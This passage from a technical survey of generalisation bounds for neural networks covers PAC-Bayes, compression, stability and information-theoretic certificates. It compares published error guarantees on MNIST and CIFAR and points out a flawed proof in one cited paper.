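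"Success" here means only that a learned filter has some fixed correlation with a teacher filter, which is much weaker than a guarantee of low error. The theorem also does not cover ReLU, which has an information exponent of 1.

### When the data are sufficient but training fails

A task can need few examples and still be very hard for gradient descent. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies labels that depend on k consecutive bits out of N. For N = 784 and k = 10, there are 775 possible positions and 2^1,024 functions of ten bits. The finite-class bound gives an error of at most 5% with probability 95% from about 14,400 examples. A computer can search the 775 positions quickly.

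Gradient descent on a fully connected network fails if the label is the parity of the ten bits, meaning whether an odd or even number of them are 1. The random starting weights have the same distribution for every bit, so ten consecutive bits are no easier to find than any other ten. There are more than 10²² sets of ten bits, and their parities are uncorrelated on random inputs, so the starting gradient can be noticeably related to only a tiny fraction of them. For 600 hidden units with a bounded activation function, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's bound limits the typical length of the first-layer gradient to about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Random variation in a sample of 60,000 examples would hide a gradient this small.

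When k is of order log N, a convolutional network of polynomial size can learn any such pattern by gradient descent in polynomial time. The proof uses on the order of N⁴ examples, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε, so it gives little indication of how many are needed in practice. A locally connected network does just as well because the pattern always appears in the same place, so weight sharing gives no advantage. Weight sharing does help in Lahoti and colleagues' task, because the signal moves.

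However, weight sharing does not make every convolutional network easy to train. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) prove this for statistical-query algorithms in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*. These algorithms receive averages over the data distribution, each with an error of up to τ, and never see individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description because it uses the data through average gradients. Estimating one average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples.

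For a fixed τ, it takes at least on the order of 2^N/N queries to learn the class of yes-or-no functions of N bits that stay the same when the bits are shifted around a ring. Without this symmetry it would take about 2^N, so the N shifts reduce the number of queries only by a factor of N. For 784 bits, that is a reduction from about 10²³⁶ to 10²³³. A larger symmetry can reduce the number far more. If the functions stay the same under every reordering of the bits, they depend only on how many bits are 1, and the number of queries falls to order √N.

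Learning the class of all shift-invariant functions would also take an enormous number of examples, because the class is so large. Kiani and colleagues' result for convolutional networks is more informative, because it concerns networks with only about N² parameters. These networks have Gaussian inputs and one convolution layer, whose number of channels is proportional to N. To learn them, methods that use only correlations with the labels, such as gradient descent on the squared error, still need either exponentially many queries or extremely precise answers. In an experiment with 50 inputs and 500 examples, a large convolutional network fitted the training data from one of these hard functions but failed to generalise.

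The theorem concerns worst-case functions whose filters span the whole input, so it does not apply to network B, which has 3×3 filters. Kiani and colleagues also suggest that symmetric networks with a fixed number of channels may be learnable in polynomial time, because other researchers have proved this for ordinary ReLU networks with a fixed number of hidden units.

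## Computing a guarantee for one trained network

None of the general bounds so far guarantees anything useful about network A with real weights. But there is a much easier way to find out how often a trained network errs, which is to test it on labelled images that played no part in training. For those images the network is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05,

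true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ)/20,000) = test error + 1.2 percentage points.

The exact binomial distribution gives a tighter bound. We take the largest true error rate at which the probability of making the observed number of mistakes or fewer on 10,000 images is at least δ. For a network that makes 200 mistakes, this bound is 2.25%, compared with 3.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

The test-set bound is the baseline for judging any other certificate, but it has two drawbacks. It requires labelled images that could have been used for training, and it weakens when the test set is reused. Someone who tries a thousand networks on the same 10,000 images and keeps the best needs a union bound, which raises the allowance added to the test error from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

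A bound calculated from the training set needs no separate test images and can hold for every network in a family at once, however we choose among them. We can also train a network to make the bound small. The bound relates the error rate to a property of the network, such as the number of bits needed to describe it, though even a tight bound may not explain the error rate.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem

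Most numerical certificates for neural networks come from PAC-Bayes theory, which replaces the single trained network with a probability distribution Q over networks. To classify an image, the randomised predictor draws a network from Q and returns that network's prediction. Its training error and true error are the averages of the individual networks' errors over Q.

We compare Q with a second distribution P, called the prior, which we must fix without looking at the training data. Q is called the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much Q differs from P. It is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats).

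With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q then satisfies

kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The small kl compares two error rates: kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). David McAllester proved the theorem, and Andreas Maurer tightened it in 2004 (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, *Bound to Disagree*, 2026).

1. Take one fixed network with true error p, and average exp(n·kl(training error‖p)) over all possible samples. The exponential cancels p out of the binomial probabilities, so the average is the same for every network. It is about 307 at n = 60,000, and at most 2√n for any n of at least 8.
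2. Average over networks drawn from P as well. Because P does not depend on the sample, the result is still at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the actual sample exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Move from P to Q. For any function f of the network, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over P. Put f = n·kl.
4. Since kl is convex, its value at the average errors is at most its average value. Divide by n.

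If P gives equal probability to every member of a finite class H and Q picks out one of them, the divergence is ln|H|, and the result is the finite-class bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. If the weights are real-valued and P is Gaussian, a Q concentrated on a single network has infinite divergence from P, so Q must be spread out.

Suppose a weight has prior mean w₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and training gives it mean w and standard deviation σ. Its contribution to the divergence is

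ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (w − w₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½.

A weight whose distribution has not changed adds nothing to the KL divergence. Halving a weight's standard deviation adds 0.32 nats, even if its mean stays the same. Halving it for all 471,601 parameters of network A would add 150,000 nats and push the bound above 90%, so most of the weights have to stay about as uncertain as they were at the start.

### From the theorem to a number

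The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Fix a prior, for example a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights. If we want to choose its variance later, we list the candidates now and divide δ among them.
2. Train the means and standard deviations of Q by gradient descent on the bound itself, drawing new weights at each step. The error rate has no useful gradient, so a bounded version of cross-entropy stands in for it.
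3. Freeze Q, draw many networks from it and count their errors on the training set. This only estimates the training error of Q, so we add an allowance for the sampling.
4. Compute the divergence from the formula above.
5. Invert the bound. The certificate is the largest p for which kl(training error‖p) does not exceed the right-hand side.

The third step can be slow because it commonly involves drawing 150,000 sets of weights and testing each on the whole training set. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, follow a suggestion by Felix Biggs and draw new weights for every image, which gives the same confidence with 150,000 single-image evaluations.

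In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) applied this procedure to a network with the same architecture as network A. They also used the same task, classifying digits as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They first used SGD to train an ordinary network, which had a test error of 1.8%, and then optimised Q starting from that network's weights.

The resulting randomised network had a training error of 2.8%, a test error of 3.4% and a divergence of 5,144 nats, or one bit for every 64 parameters. The certified upper bound on its error was 16.1%. Using the simpler square-root form of the bound, √(…/2n), in place of the last step of the procedure would have given 24.5%.

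For comparison, they listed an upper bound of 26 million on the VC dimension of the same network, hundreds of times the number of images. Bartlett and colleagues' formula gives 15.3 million. When they repeated the experiment with random labels, the divergence rose to about 200,000 nats and the certificate correctly became vacuous.

Poorly chosen prior and posterior distributions can make the bound vacuous. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) calculated a baseline in which every weight had a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the same noise was added to every trained weight. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.048, so each weight added about 2.5 nats to the KL divergence, and the bound was 148%. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a much tighter bound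 by centring the prior on the starting weights and letting each weight have its own noise level.

### Networks with binary units

Randomising the weights also solves a training problem for networks whose units output −1 or +1. A small change in the weights usually leaves such an output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. But if the weights are Gaussian with mean w and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output on input x is erf(w·x/(√2·‖x‖)), where erf is the error function, and this varies smoothly with w. When w·x equals ‖x‖, the unit outputs +1 with probability 84%, and its average output is 0.68.

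Letarte, Germain and colleagues (2019), in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, used this to train binary-unit networks directly on a PAC-Bayes bound. In a deeper network, the average must cover every pattern of hidden outputs. A layer of 600 units has 2^600 patterns, so in practice we sample them. The prior and Q have the same variance, so the divergence is half the squared distance the weights have moved.

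However, making the hidden units reliable raises the error bound. Suppose the weights start at zero and each of 600 hidden units must give its intended sign with probability 98% on some image of length 1. Each weight vector then needs a length of about 2, so the hidden layer adds at least 1,200 nats to the KL divergence, and with 60,000 images the certified error cannot fall below 2%. The guarantee covers the randomised network, and the network that outputs the sign of the average output has at most twice the randomised network's error.

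### Networks that fit in few bits

A compression bound avoids randomisation by choosing a prior that gives some individual networks positive probability. We fix in advance a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a network with a codeword of l bits the prior probability 2^(−l). These probabilities add up to at most 1. If Q puts all its probability on one such network, its divergence from the prior is l·ln 2. A network that takes few bits to describe therefore belongs to a small effective class, however large the architecture it came from.

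To guarantee an error of at most 5% for a network that fits all 60,000 training labels, the network must be described in at most about 4,400 bits, or 550 bytes. Network A takes 1.9 million bytes at 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of about 3,500.

*Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018) builds on the observation that trained networks damp random noise much more than their spectral norms would suggest. Each weight matrix can therefore be replaced by a combination of fixed random matrices that has few coefficients. For VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting estimate was orders of magnitude below earlier norm-based bounds. The estimate omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it does not certify an error rate, and the theorem covers only the compressed network.

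Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2019) computed error bounds for trained networks in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*. They removed most of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and rounded the rest, which reduced its size on MNIST from 168 to about 8 kilobytes. Adding noise to the remaining weights saved almost 2 kilobytes more. They certified an error of at most 46%. Most of this bound comes from the description length, since at 0.85 bits per training image the finite-class formula gives 45% even for a network with no training errors. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they certified an error of at most 96.5% for a compressed MobileNet, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. Both bounds apply to the compressed network with noise added to its weights.

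Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built the compression into training. They wrote the weights as the starting weights plus a fixed random matrix times a short vector, and trained only the vector. They then rounded its entries to a few learned values and encoded them. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, list the resulting upper bounds on error as 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100, where guessing gives 90%, 90% and 99%. Again, the guarantee applies to the rounded network, which nobody would otherwise deploy.

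A network can also have a short description in terms of its training data. If we can rebuild it from k of the n examples, we can test it on the other n − k, provided we take a union bound over all subsets of size k. Suppose a network can be rebuilt from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images and makes no errors on the other 59,000. The sample-compression theorem that Bazinet and colleagues use then bounds its error rate on new images by 8.3%. The Pick-To-Learn algorithm finds such subsets by repeatedly adding examples on which the current network does badly.

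### Learning the prior from data

The larger part of a PAC-Bayes bound is often the KL divergence between the posterior over networks and an uninformed prior. A better prior reduces this term. We can train the prior on one part of the data if we evaluate the bound on the rest, because the prior is then independent of the images used to evaluate the bound.

*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2021) computes a guarantee for a trained network using Gaussian priors. For a fully connected network on MNIST, Göring and colleagues list the resulting upper bound on the error as about 2.3%, with a test error of about 1.4%. The bound applies to a randomised network and uses no images beyond the training set.

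However, a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior trained on data can be looser than an ordinary test-set bound. Suppose half of the images train the prior, and the second stage of training then changes nothing. The divergence between the posterior and the prior is zero, so the bound amounts to a test of the prior on the other 30,000 images. At an observed error of 1.4%, the PAC-Bayes formula gives a bound of 1.7%, while an ordinary test-set bound on the same images gives 1.6%.

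Lampert and colleagues point out that in practice, the posterior in deeper networks stays close to a learned prior, so the certificate is in effect a held-out test. When Bazinet and colleagues trained such networks, the divergence between posterior and prior was 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5,144 in Dziugaite and Roy's work.

Lampert and colleagues learn the prior from the same images used to compute the bound, and enlarge the bound to account for what the prior could have learned from them. This training has to be differentially private. In the strictest version of this condition, replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^a. DP-SGD, a private form of SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every update.

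The charge is a quantity called approximate max-information, I. Apart from a small failure probability β, any event involving both the prior and the data is at most e^I times as likely as it would be if the prior came from separate data. If the PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability δ₀ for an independent prior, it fails with probability at most e^I·δ₀ + β for the private one. Setting both terms to δ/2 gives

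kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + I + ln(4√n/δ))/n.

Under the strict condition, Lampert and colleagues show that I is at most n·a²/8 + a·√(n·ln(1/β)/2). With n = 60,000, a = 0.4 and β = 0.025, that is about 1,300 nats. DP-SGD satisfies only weaker versions of the condition, and their main contribution is to bound I with explicit constants for those versions. The leading term grows in proportion to n, so stronger privacy reduces its size per example, but more data at the same privacy level does not.

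They tested this on MNIST with a fully connected network of 1.2 million parameters and ten classes:

| Prior | Training error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the data | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| Private, each image used once | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| Private, several passes with random batches | 14.4% | 23.3% |

These figures are for randomised networks and need no additional data. In the last row, the max-information accounts for 1,224 of roughly 1,500 nats. The theorem also covers the private network itself, without randomising its predictions, and certifies it at 24.8%. For a convolutional network with 13.2 million parameters on CIFAR-10, the certificate of the randomised network was 75.7%, while a data-independent prior gave no guarantee. This is a real guarantee for a large network in its ordinary form, but the network is a poor classifier. It misclassified 65% of its training images,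 largely because privacy makes training harder.

### Certifying the network as trained

Most of these certificates require a network that is random, compressed or trained in an unusual way. Two papers from 2026 certify an ordinary network without changing it, both by comparing it with something easier to certify.

Bazinet and colleagues use a second network, the surrogate. If two networks give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so their true errors differ by at most the probability that they disagree. Measuring disagreement takes no labels. Therefore,

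true error of the network ≤ certificate of the surrogate + upper bound on the disagreement.

In their experiments, a fifth of the training images remaining after validation served as the unlabelled set. The networks to certify were a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 5.84%. The certificates depended heavily on the kind of surrogate:

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
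|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.4% |
| Compressed to few bits | 3.45% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.1% |

The disagreement step turns a certificate for a compressed network into one for the original. On MNIST it adds one percentage point to the compressed network's certificate of 2.45%, and on CIFAR-10 it adds 15. For the same networks, the norm-based bound of Galanti and colleagues is about 3 × 10⁸% on MNIST and 4 × 10²¹% on CIFAR-10.

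The proof supports the method, but PAC-Bayes and compression contribute little to the headline figures of 1.79% and 17.4%. A surrogate trained on a random subset of the labelled images is tested on the rest, so its certificate is a test-set bound. That bound applies to a single surrogate, but Bazinet and colleagues report the surrogates whose own bounds are tightest. Selecting them this way requires a union bound over the candidates, though for a hundred candidates this would add only 4.6 to ln(1/δ).

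Labelling the disagreement set would have given much stronger guarantees, because testing the original networks directly on that many labelled images would certify them at about 0.7% and 6.5%. The method is therefore most useful when labels are expensive and unlabelled images are plentiful.

Göring and colleagues compare the network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. It takes the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, finds the training images with the most similar numbers, and returns their majority label. The procedure divides the training set into five parts and trains an additional network on each choice of four. The certificate is then the sum of upper bounds on three rates:

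- the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the part left out
- its disagreement with the additional network on the same images
- the disagreement between the additional network and the one trained on everything, measured on unlabelled images.

The guarantee is an upper bound on the error of the deterministic network trained on the full set. For ResNet-18 on MNIST, the bound was 2.6% and the test error was 0.6%. For ResNet-50, the bounds were 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, with test errors of 4.3% and 19.4%. For a fully connected network, the bound was 4.9% on MNIST but a vacuous 95.5% on CIFAR-10. As far as Göring and colleagues know, the CIFAR-100 bound is the first non-vacuous one for an unmodified network, although Lotfi and colleagues' bound of 94.6% was already better than guessing.

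The proof uses only held-out counts and a union bound, and it supports these totals. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three rates given (5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%) add up to only 8.7%. These appear to be the observed rates. Adding the theorem's allowances for chance brings the total to about 11.7%, close to the stated certificate.

Going through nearest neighbours is an indirect way to get a small bound, because the images left out have labels and could test the additional network directly. The unlabelled images in these experiments were the standard test sets, whose labels would certify an error below 4.7% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Göring and colleagues are more interested in which of the three terms is large.

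They also report much lower figures of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet for DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. These are test-set bounds for a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the model's frozen features, and they do not apply to a network trained on the task.

One of their experiments suggests why certifying a network by adding noise to its weights can sacrifice so much accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%. A nearest-neighbour classifier on the same noisy features kept 84%, so the final layer was the part most sensitive to the noise.

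### A certificate whose proof fails

Vashishtha claims certificates of 8.8% to 9.4% for convolutional networks on MNIST, regardless of the number of parameters and without additional data. The method puts the prior on data distributions instead of weights, using a Dirichlet process, which is a random distribution over possible examples. Training turns each data distribution into a network, so a prior and posterior over data distributions give a prior and posterior over networks.

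Processing cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. This part of the argument is correct. To get a number, however, Vashishtha divides the space of examples into 256 cells and calculates the divergence from the counts in the cells. Grouping examples into cells is also processing, so the result is a lower bound on the full divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound.

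With a continuous base distribution, the full divergence is infinite because the posterior always gives positive probability to the exact training images and the prior almost never does.

Each certificate in the published MNIST table equals the training error plus 8.70 percentage points, for every model from the linear classifier to the network with 4.2 million parameters. The cells depend only on the images, so shuffling the labels would not change the 8.70 points. A network that had memorised random labels would therefore receive a certificate of 8.7%, although its true error on ten classes would be 90%. Dziugaite and Roy's bound does not give a falsely low certificate in this case.

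### The certificates side by side

The table collects the MNIST results whose proofs hold. Dziugaite and Roy's has two classes and the others have ten.

| Source | Certificate | Observed error | What it covers | Data beyond the labelled training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 46% | 1% | compressed network with noise | none |
| Lampert and colleagues | 23.3% | 14.4% (training) | randomised network | none |
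| Dziugaite and Roy | 16.1% | 3.4% | randomised network | none |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6% | 1% | compressed network | none |
| Göring and colleagues | 2.6% | 0.6% | original network | unlabelled images |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 2.3% | 1.4% | randomised network | none, but part of the set trains the prior |
| Bazinet and colleagues | 1.79% | 0.50% | original network | unlabelled images |
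| Test-set bound | 0.74% | 0.6% | original network | 10,000 labelled images |

The certificates below 10% all rely on images held out from some stage of training. Without held-out images, the best certificate for MNIST is Lotfi and colleagues' 11.6%, more than ten times the network's test error.

### Mistakes that invalidate a certificate

1. Choosing the prior after seeing the data. If we centre the prior on the trained weights, the divergence almost disappears, and the "certificate" is little more than the training error. It is easier to overlook a prior variance or an architecture that somebody chose because it had worked well on the same images.

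2. Forgetting the union bound over settings. This is a pity, because it is cheap in a PAC-Bayes bound. A thousand combinations add 6.9 nats, when the weights typically cost thousands. Lampert and colleagues include up to 100 combinations of training settings and ten prior variances.

3. Certifying a randomised network and reporting the deterministic one. Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% does not apply to the SGD-trained network with the 1.8% test error. A majority vote over Q is wrong only where at least half of the networks are wrong, so its error is at most twice that of the randomised network, here 32%. The single network with the average weights is a different predictor again, and the theorem does not cover it.

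4. Analysing one algorithm and running another. In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy proved a bound for private priors that come from exact samples of a certain distribution. In the experiments they approximated those samples with noisy gradient descent, which, as Lampert and colleagues note, the guarantee does not formally cover.

5. Treating an estimated training error as exact. With 150,000 draws from Q and a failure probability of 1%, a measured training error of 2.8% becomes 2.9%. With 100 draws it becomes 11.7%, before the theorem has charged anything for the weights.

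## Deriving bounds from the training algorithm

A uniform bound has to hold for every network in the class, including networks that fit all the training labels and fail on new images. Golikov points out that such networks are easy to construct by training on the real data plus a second set with random labels. Ordinary training seldom returns such a network, so a bound on the network it returns can be smaller, but deriving that bound requires some knowledge of how the algorithm behaves.

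### Replacing one training example

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one example barely changes the network it returns. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) used this idea to derive a bound for SGD in *Train faster, generalize better*.

1. Relate the gap to a swap. Train on a sample, then train again with a new example z in place of one of its members. The second network has trained on z, so its average loss on z is the average training loss. The first has not, so its average loss on z is the average true loss. The expected generalisation gap is therefore exactly the average amount by which training on z lowers the loss on z, an identity that Zhao also proves.

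2. Track the drift. Run SGD on both samples from the same starting weights, picking examples from the same positions in the same order. Suppose the gradient is never longer than G and each step has size α. With probability 1/n, a step picks the swapped example, which pushes the two runs apart by at most 2αG. Every other step uses the same example in both runs. If the loss is convex and smooth and α is small enough, such a step never increases the distance between them. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2αGT/n.

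3. Turn the drift into a gap. The loss changes at most G times as fast as the weights, so

 expected gap ≤ 2G²αT/n.

The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, and T/n is the number of passes through the data. For logistic regression on images of length 1, G is 1, so the bound is twice the step size times the number of passes. For ten passes, the bound is 0.2 with a step size of 0.01 and 0.02 with a step size of 0.001. These values bound the gap in logistic loss, and the error rate is at most 1.44 times that loss. Longer training lowers the training loss but raises the bound on the gap, so there is a best time to stop.

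Weight decay removes the bound's dependence on training time. With a penalty of 0.005 times the squared length of the weights, every shared step brings the two runs closer together, and the drift between them levels off. For 60,000 images, the bound is then about 0.004.

### Why the argument weakens for networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so two training runs can move apart even when they train on the same example. If the gradient changes at most β times as fast as the weights, a step of size α on the same example can multiply the distance between the two runs' weights by up to 1 + αβ. With β = 1 and α = 0.01, this bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of about e^600 in one pass through 60,000 images, taken one at a time.

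Hardt and colleagues control this growth by shrinking the step size to c/t at step t. The steps then add up to only about c·ln T. SGD also usually takes many steps before it first picks the swapped example, by which time the steps are small. For a loss between 0 and 1, they obtain

expected gap ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cG²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

With β, c and G all equal to 1, ten passes through 60,000 images give a bound of 3.7%, but the sizes of the 600,000 steps add up to only 13.9. That is the same total as 1,390 steps of size 0.01, or about 2% of one pass. With β = 10, the bound is 350%. ReLU networks do not strictly satisfy the assumptions for any β, because their gradients are discontinuous. The theory supports some common practices, since weight decay offsets part of β, and gradient clipping and dropout reduce G.

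In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) allow larger steps for networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^H. Only the direction of the weights affects the classification in these networks. A step of size α on weights of length r changes their direction as much as a step of size αr^(H−2) on weights of length 1. With the loss they use, the weights shrink during training, so for H = 3, steps of order 1/√t affect the direction like steps of order 1/t. In their experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the larger steps trained the network faster and gave better accuracy.

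Without biases, network A has H = 2, so the two step sizes are equal, and network B has H = 4, for which their formula allows even constant steps. However, the theorem assumes noisy labels and a training loss that stays above half the lowest achievable true loss. This excludes interpolating networks, which most need explaining.

Another approach studies where training might end rather than the path it takes. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, among networks that fit the data, those with the smallest weights are stable if they contain a stable block of layers followed by a low-rank weight matrix.

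Rounding weights to low precision adds another source of drift, because it can send two nearly equal weights to different values. For convex, smooth losses with a single parameter, *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) gives a bound of (2αG + Δ)GT/n, where Δ is the spacing between permitted values. With G = 1, α = 0.01 and Δ = 1/256, rounding adds about 20% to the bound. Outside this simplest case, the bound can grow with T² during the first pass.

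### Computing stability instead of assuming it

The constants β and G are rarely known for a network. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) instead compute an interval for each weight during training, wide enough to contain the weight's value in every run in which up to k examples have been replaced. These intervals bound how much the loss on any given input can change.

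This shows how stable training is on one sample, while the expected gap is an average over all samples. To connect them, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker multiply the stability bound for each number of swaps k by e^(−k/√n), take the largest result, and multiply it by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 for δ = 0.05. With 60,000 images, the exponential reduces the bound for 245 swaps only by a factor of e, so the intervals must stay narrow even when hundreds of images change.

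The resulting bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones that are also guaranteed to hold. The experiments covered toy data, a small network on MNIST, and classifiers trained on the outputs of ResNet-18 and several language models. Some rival estimates were smaller but fell below the true gap. The bounds loosen with depth and training time because the intervals overestimate what training can reach. They also apply to the gap averaged over samples, so they do not guarantee the gap for a particular trained network.

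### Charging for what the weights reveal

Information-based bounds measure how much the trained weights reveal about the whole sample. The measure is the mutual information I, the average reduction in uncertainty about the sample once we know the weights. Daniel Russo and James Zou in 2016, and Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky in 2017, derived bounds of this kind. For a loss between 0 and 1,

expected gap ≤ √(I/(2n)).

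The bound guarantees a gap of at most 5% on 60,000 images only if the mutual information is at most 300 nats, or about one bit for every 139 images. Mutual information is also the average KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound with the best possible prior, so the two kinds of bound depend on nearly the same quantity.

Real-valued weights can encode the entire sample, which makes I infinite for most deterministic training. Adding noise to the weights makes I finite. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) adds the noise only in the proof, to an imaginary copy of the weights, and bounds the information that copy contains about the sample. The copy and the real network can have different errors, so the bound has to account for the difference.

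A double-size sample avoids the problem without noise. Draw n pairs of examples and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member to train on. The question is now how much the weights reveal about the coins, given all 2n examples. The answer can never exceed n bits. Writing J for this information in nats, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proved in 2020 that

expected gap ≤ √(2J/n).

For 60,000 pairs, J is at most 41,589 nats, and a gap of at most 5% allows 75.

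We can reduce the information term in the bound further by counting only what the network's errors on the 2n examples reveal about the coins. If the network fits every training label, its errors reveal the coin for a pair only when it misclassifies the unused member, which happens with probability equal to its true error. A true error of 3% therefore reveals 0.03 bits per pair when we treat the pairs separately. For such networks, the sharpest bounds of this type convert 0.03 bits back into an error of 3%. The bound is exact, but computing it requires knowing the error on unused labelled examples.

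Bazinet and colleagues report that bounds using the double-size sample tend to be non-vacuous for networks trained by SGD. But they note that these bounds hold either only on average or only for the error on the unused half of the sample.

### Very wide networks as fixed kernels

For extremely wide networks, theory can predict the result of training almost exactly. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of k units and its output is divided by √k. When k is huge, each unit hardly changes during training, because many tiny changes together produce a large change in the output. The output is then almost a linear function of the changes in the weights, and the features that multiply those changes keep their initial values.

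Training such a network amounts to a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training input, using a fixed measure of similarity. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, used this to bound the error of a wide ReLU network whose hidden layer gradient descent trains until it fits the data. With images of length 1, labels of ±1 and a fixed output layer, the main term is

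true error ≤ √(2·yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

Here y is the list of n labels, and H is an n×n table of similarities between the training images. For two images at an angle of θ radians, the entry is cos θ·(π − θ)/(2π), which is the similarity of the images multiplied by the chance that a random unit is active on both.

The formula comes from the distance the weights move. To fit the labels, the hidden-layer weights have to move a total distance of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y), and networks within that distance of the starting weights have a Rademacher complexity of about √(yᵀH⁻¹y/(2n)). Unlike the bounds that require training the network and measuring its distance from the starting weights, this one can be computed from the data alone, and it doesn't include the number of hidden units.

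With two images, H has ½ on its diagonal and a single other value, h. If the images are 60° apart, h is 1/6. The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y is 2/(½ + h) when the labels agree and 2/(½ − h) when they differ:

| Angle between the images | Same label | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60° | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 10° | 2.1 | 57 |

Two nearly identical images with opposite labels are hard to fit. They are also slow to fit, because gradient descent reduces the part of the error that distinguishes them about 28 times more slowly than the part they share.

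With random labels, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is at least 2n, since the diagonal entries of H are all ½. The bound is then typically 200% or more, so it correctly gives no guarantee. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that the measure rose with the share of random labels and closely followed the trend of the test error. For 60,000 images, a bound of 50% requires yᵀH⁻¹y to be at most 7,500, and 5% requires at most 75. Some simple rules meet even the stricter limit. For example, if the labels are real-valued and each is the square of the image's component along a fixed direction, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 36 for any n.

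### How wide is wide enough?

The proof needs an enormous number of hidden units. Arora and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that requires a width of order n⁶/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H, leaving aside factors for the failure probability and the size of the starting weights. For 60,000 images, n⁶ alone is more than 10²⁸, whereas Network A has 600 hidden units. Dividing by λ⁴ increases the requirement further, because λ is at most ½. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, also note that λ tends to zero as the data grow, so the required width grows faster than n⁶.

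Li and colleagues instead assume that the starting features separate the two classes with a margin γ. For h hidden layers, ignoring logarithms and constants, a width of h¹⁶/γ⁸ is enough for a true loss of h⁶/(nγ²). Earlier bounds for deep networks either shrank more slowly with n, or grew exponentially with depth and required smooth activation functions. The powers of h and 1/γ are still large. With γ = 0.1 and 60,000 images, the loss formula gives 0.0017 for one hidden layer, at a width of 100 million, and 6.8 for four hidden layers.

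A network that fails a sufficient condition for the kernel regime may still be in that regime, but Golikov states that the kernels of realistic, finite networks do change during training. Their features therefore change too, which cannot happen under a fixed kernel. The next question is whether this change can reduce the number of examples needed.

### A task that defeats every fixed kernel

Sparse parity is a case in which they provably do. Each input has N random ±1 pixels, and the label is the product of k of them. The learner does not know which k.

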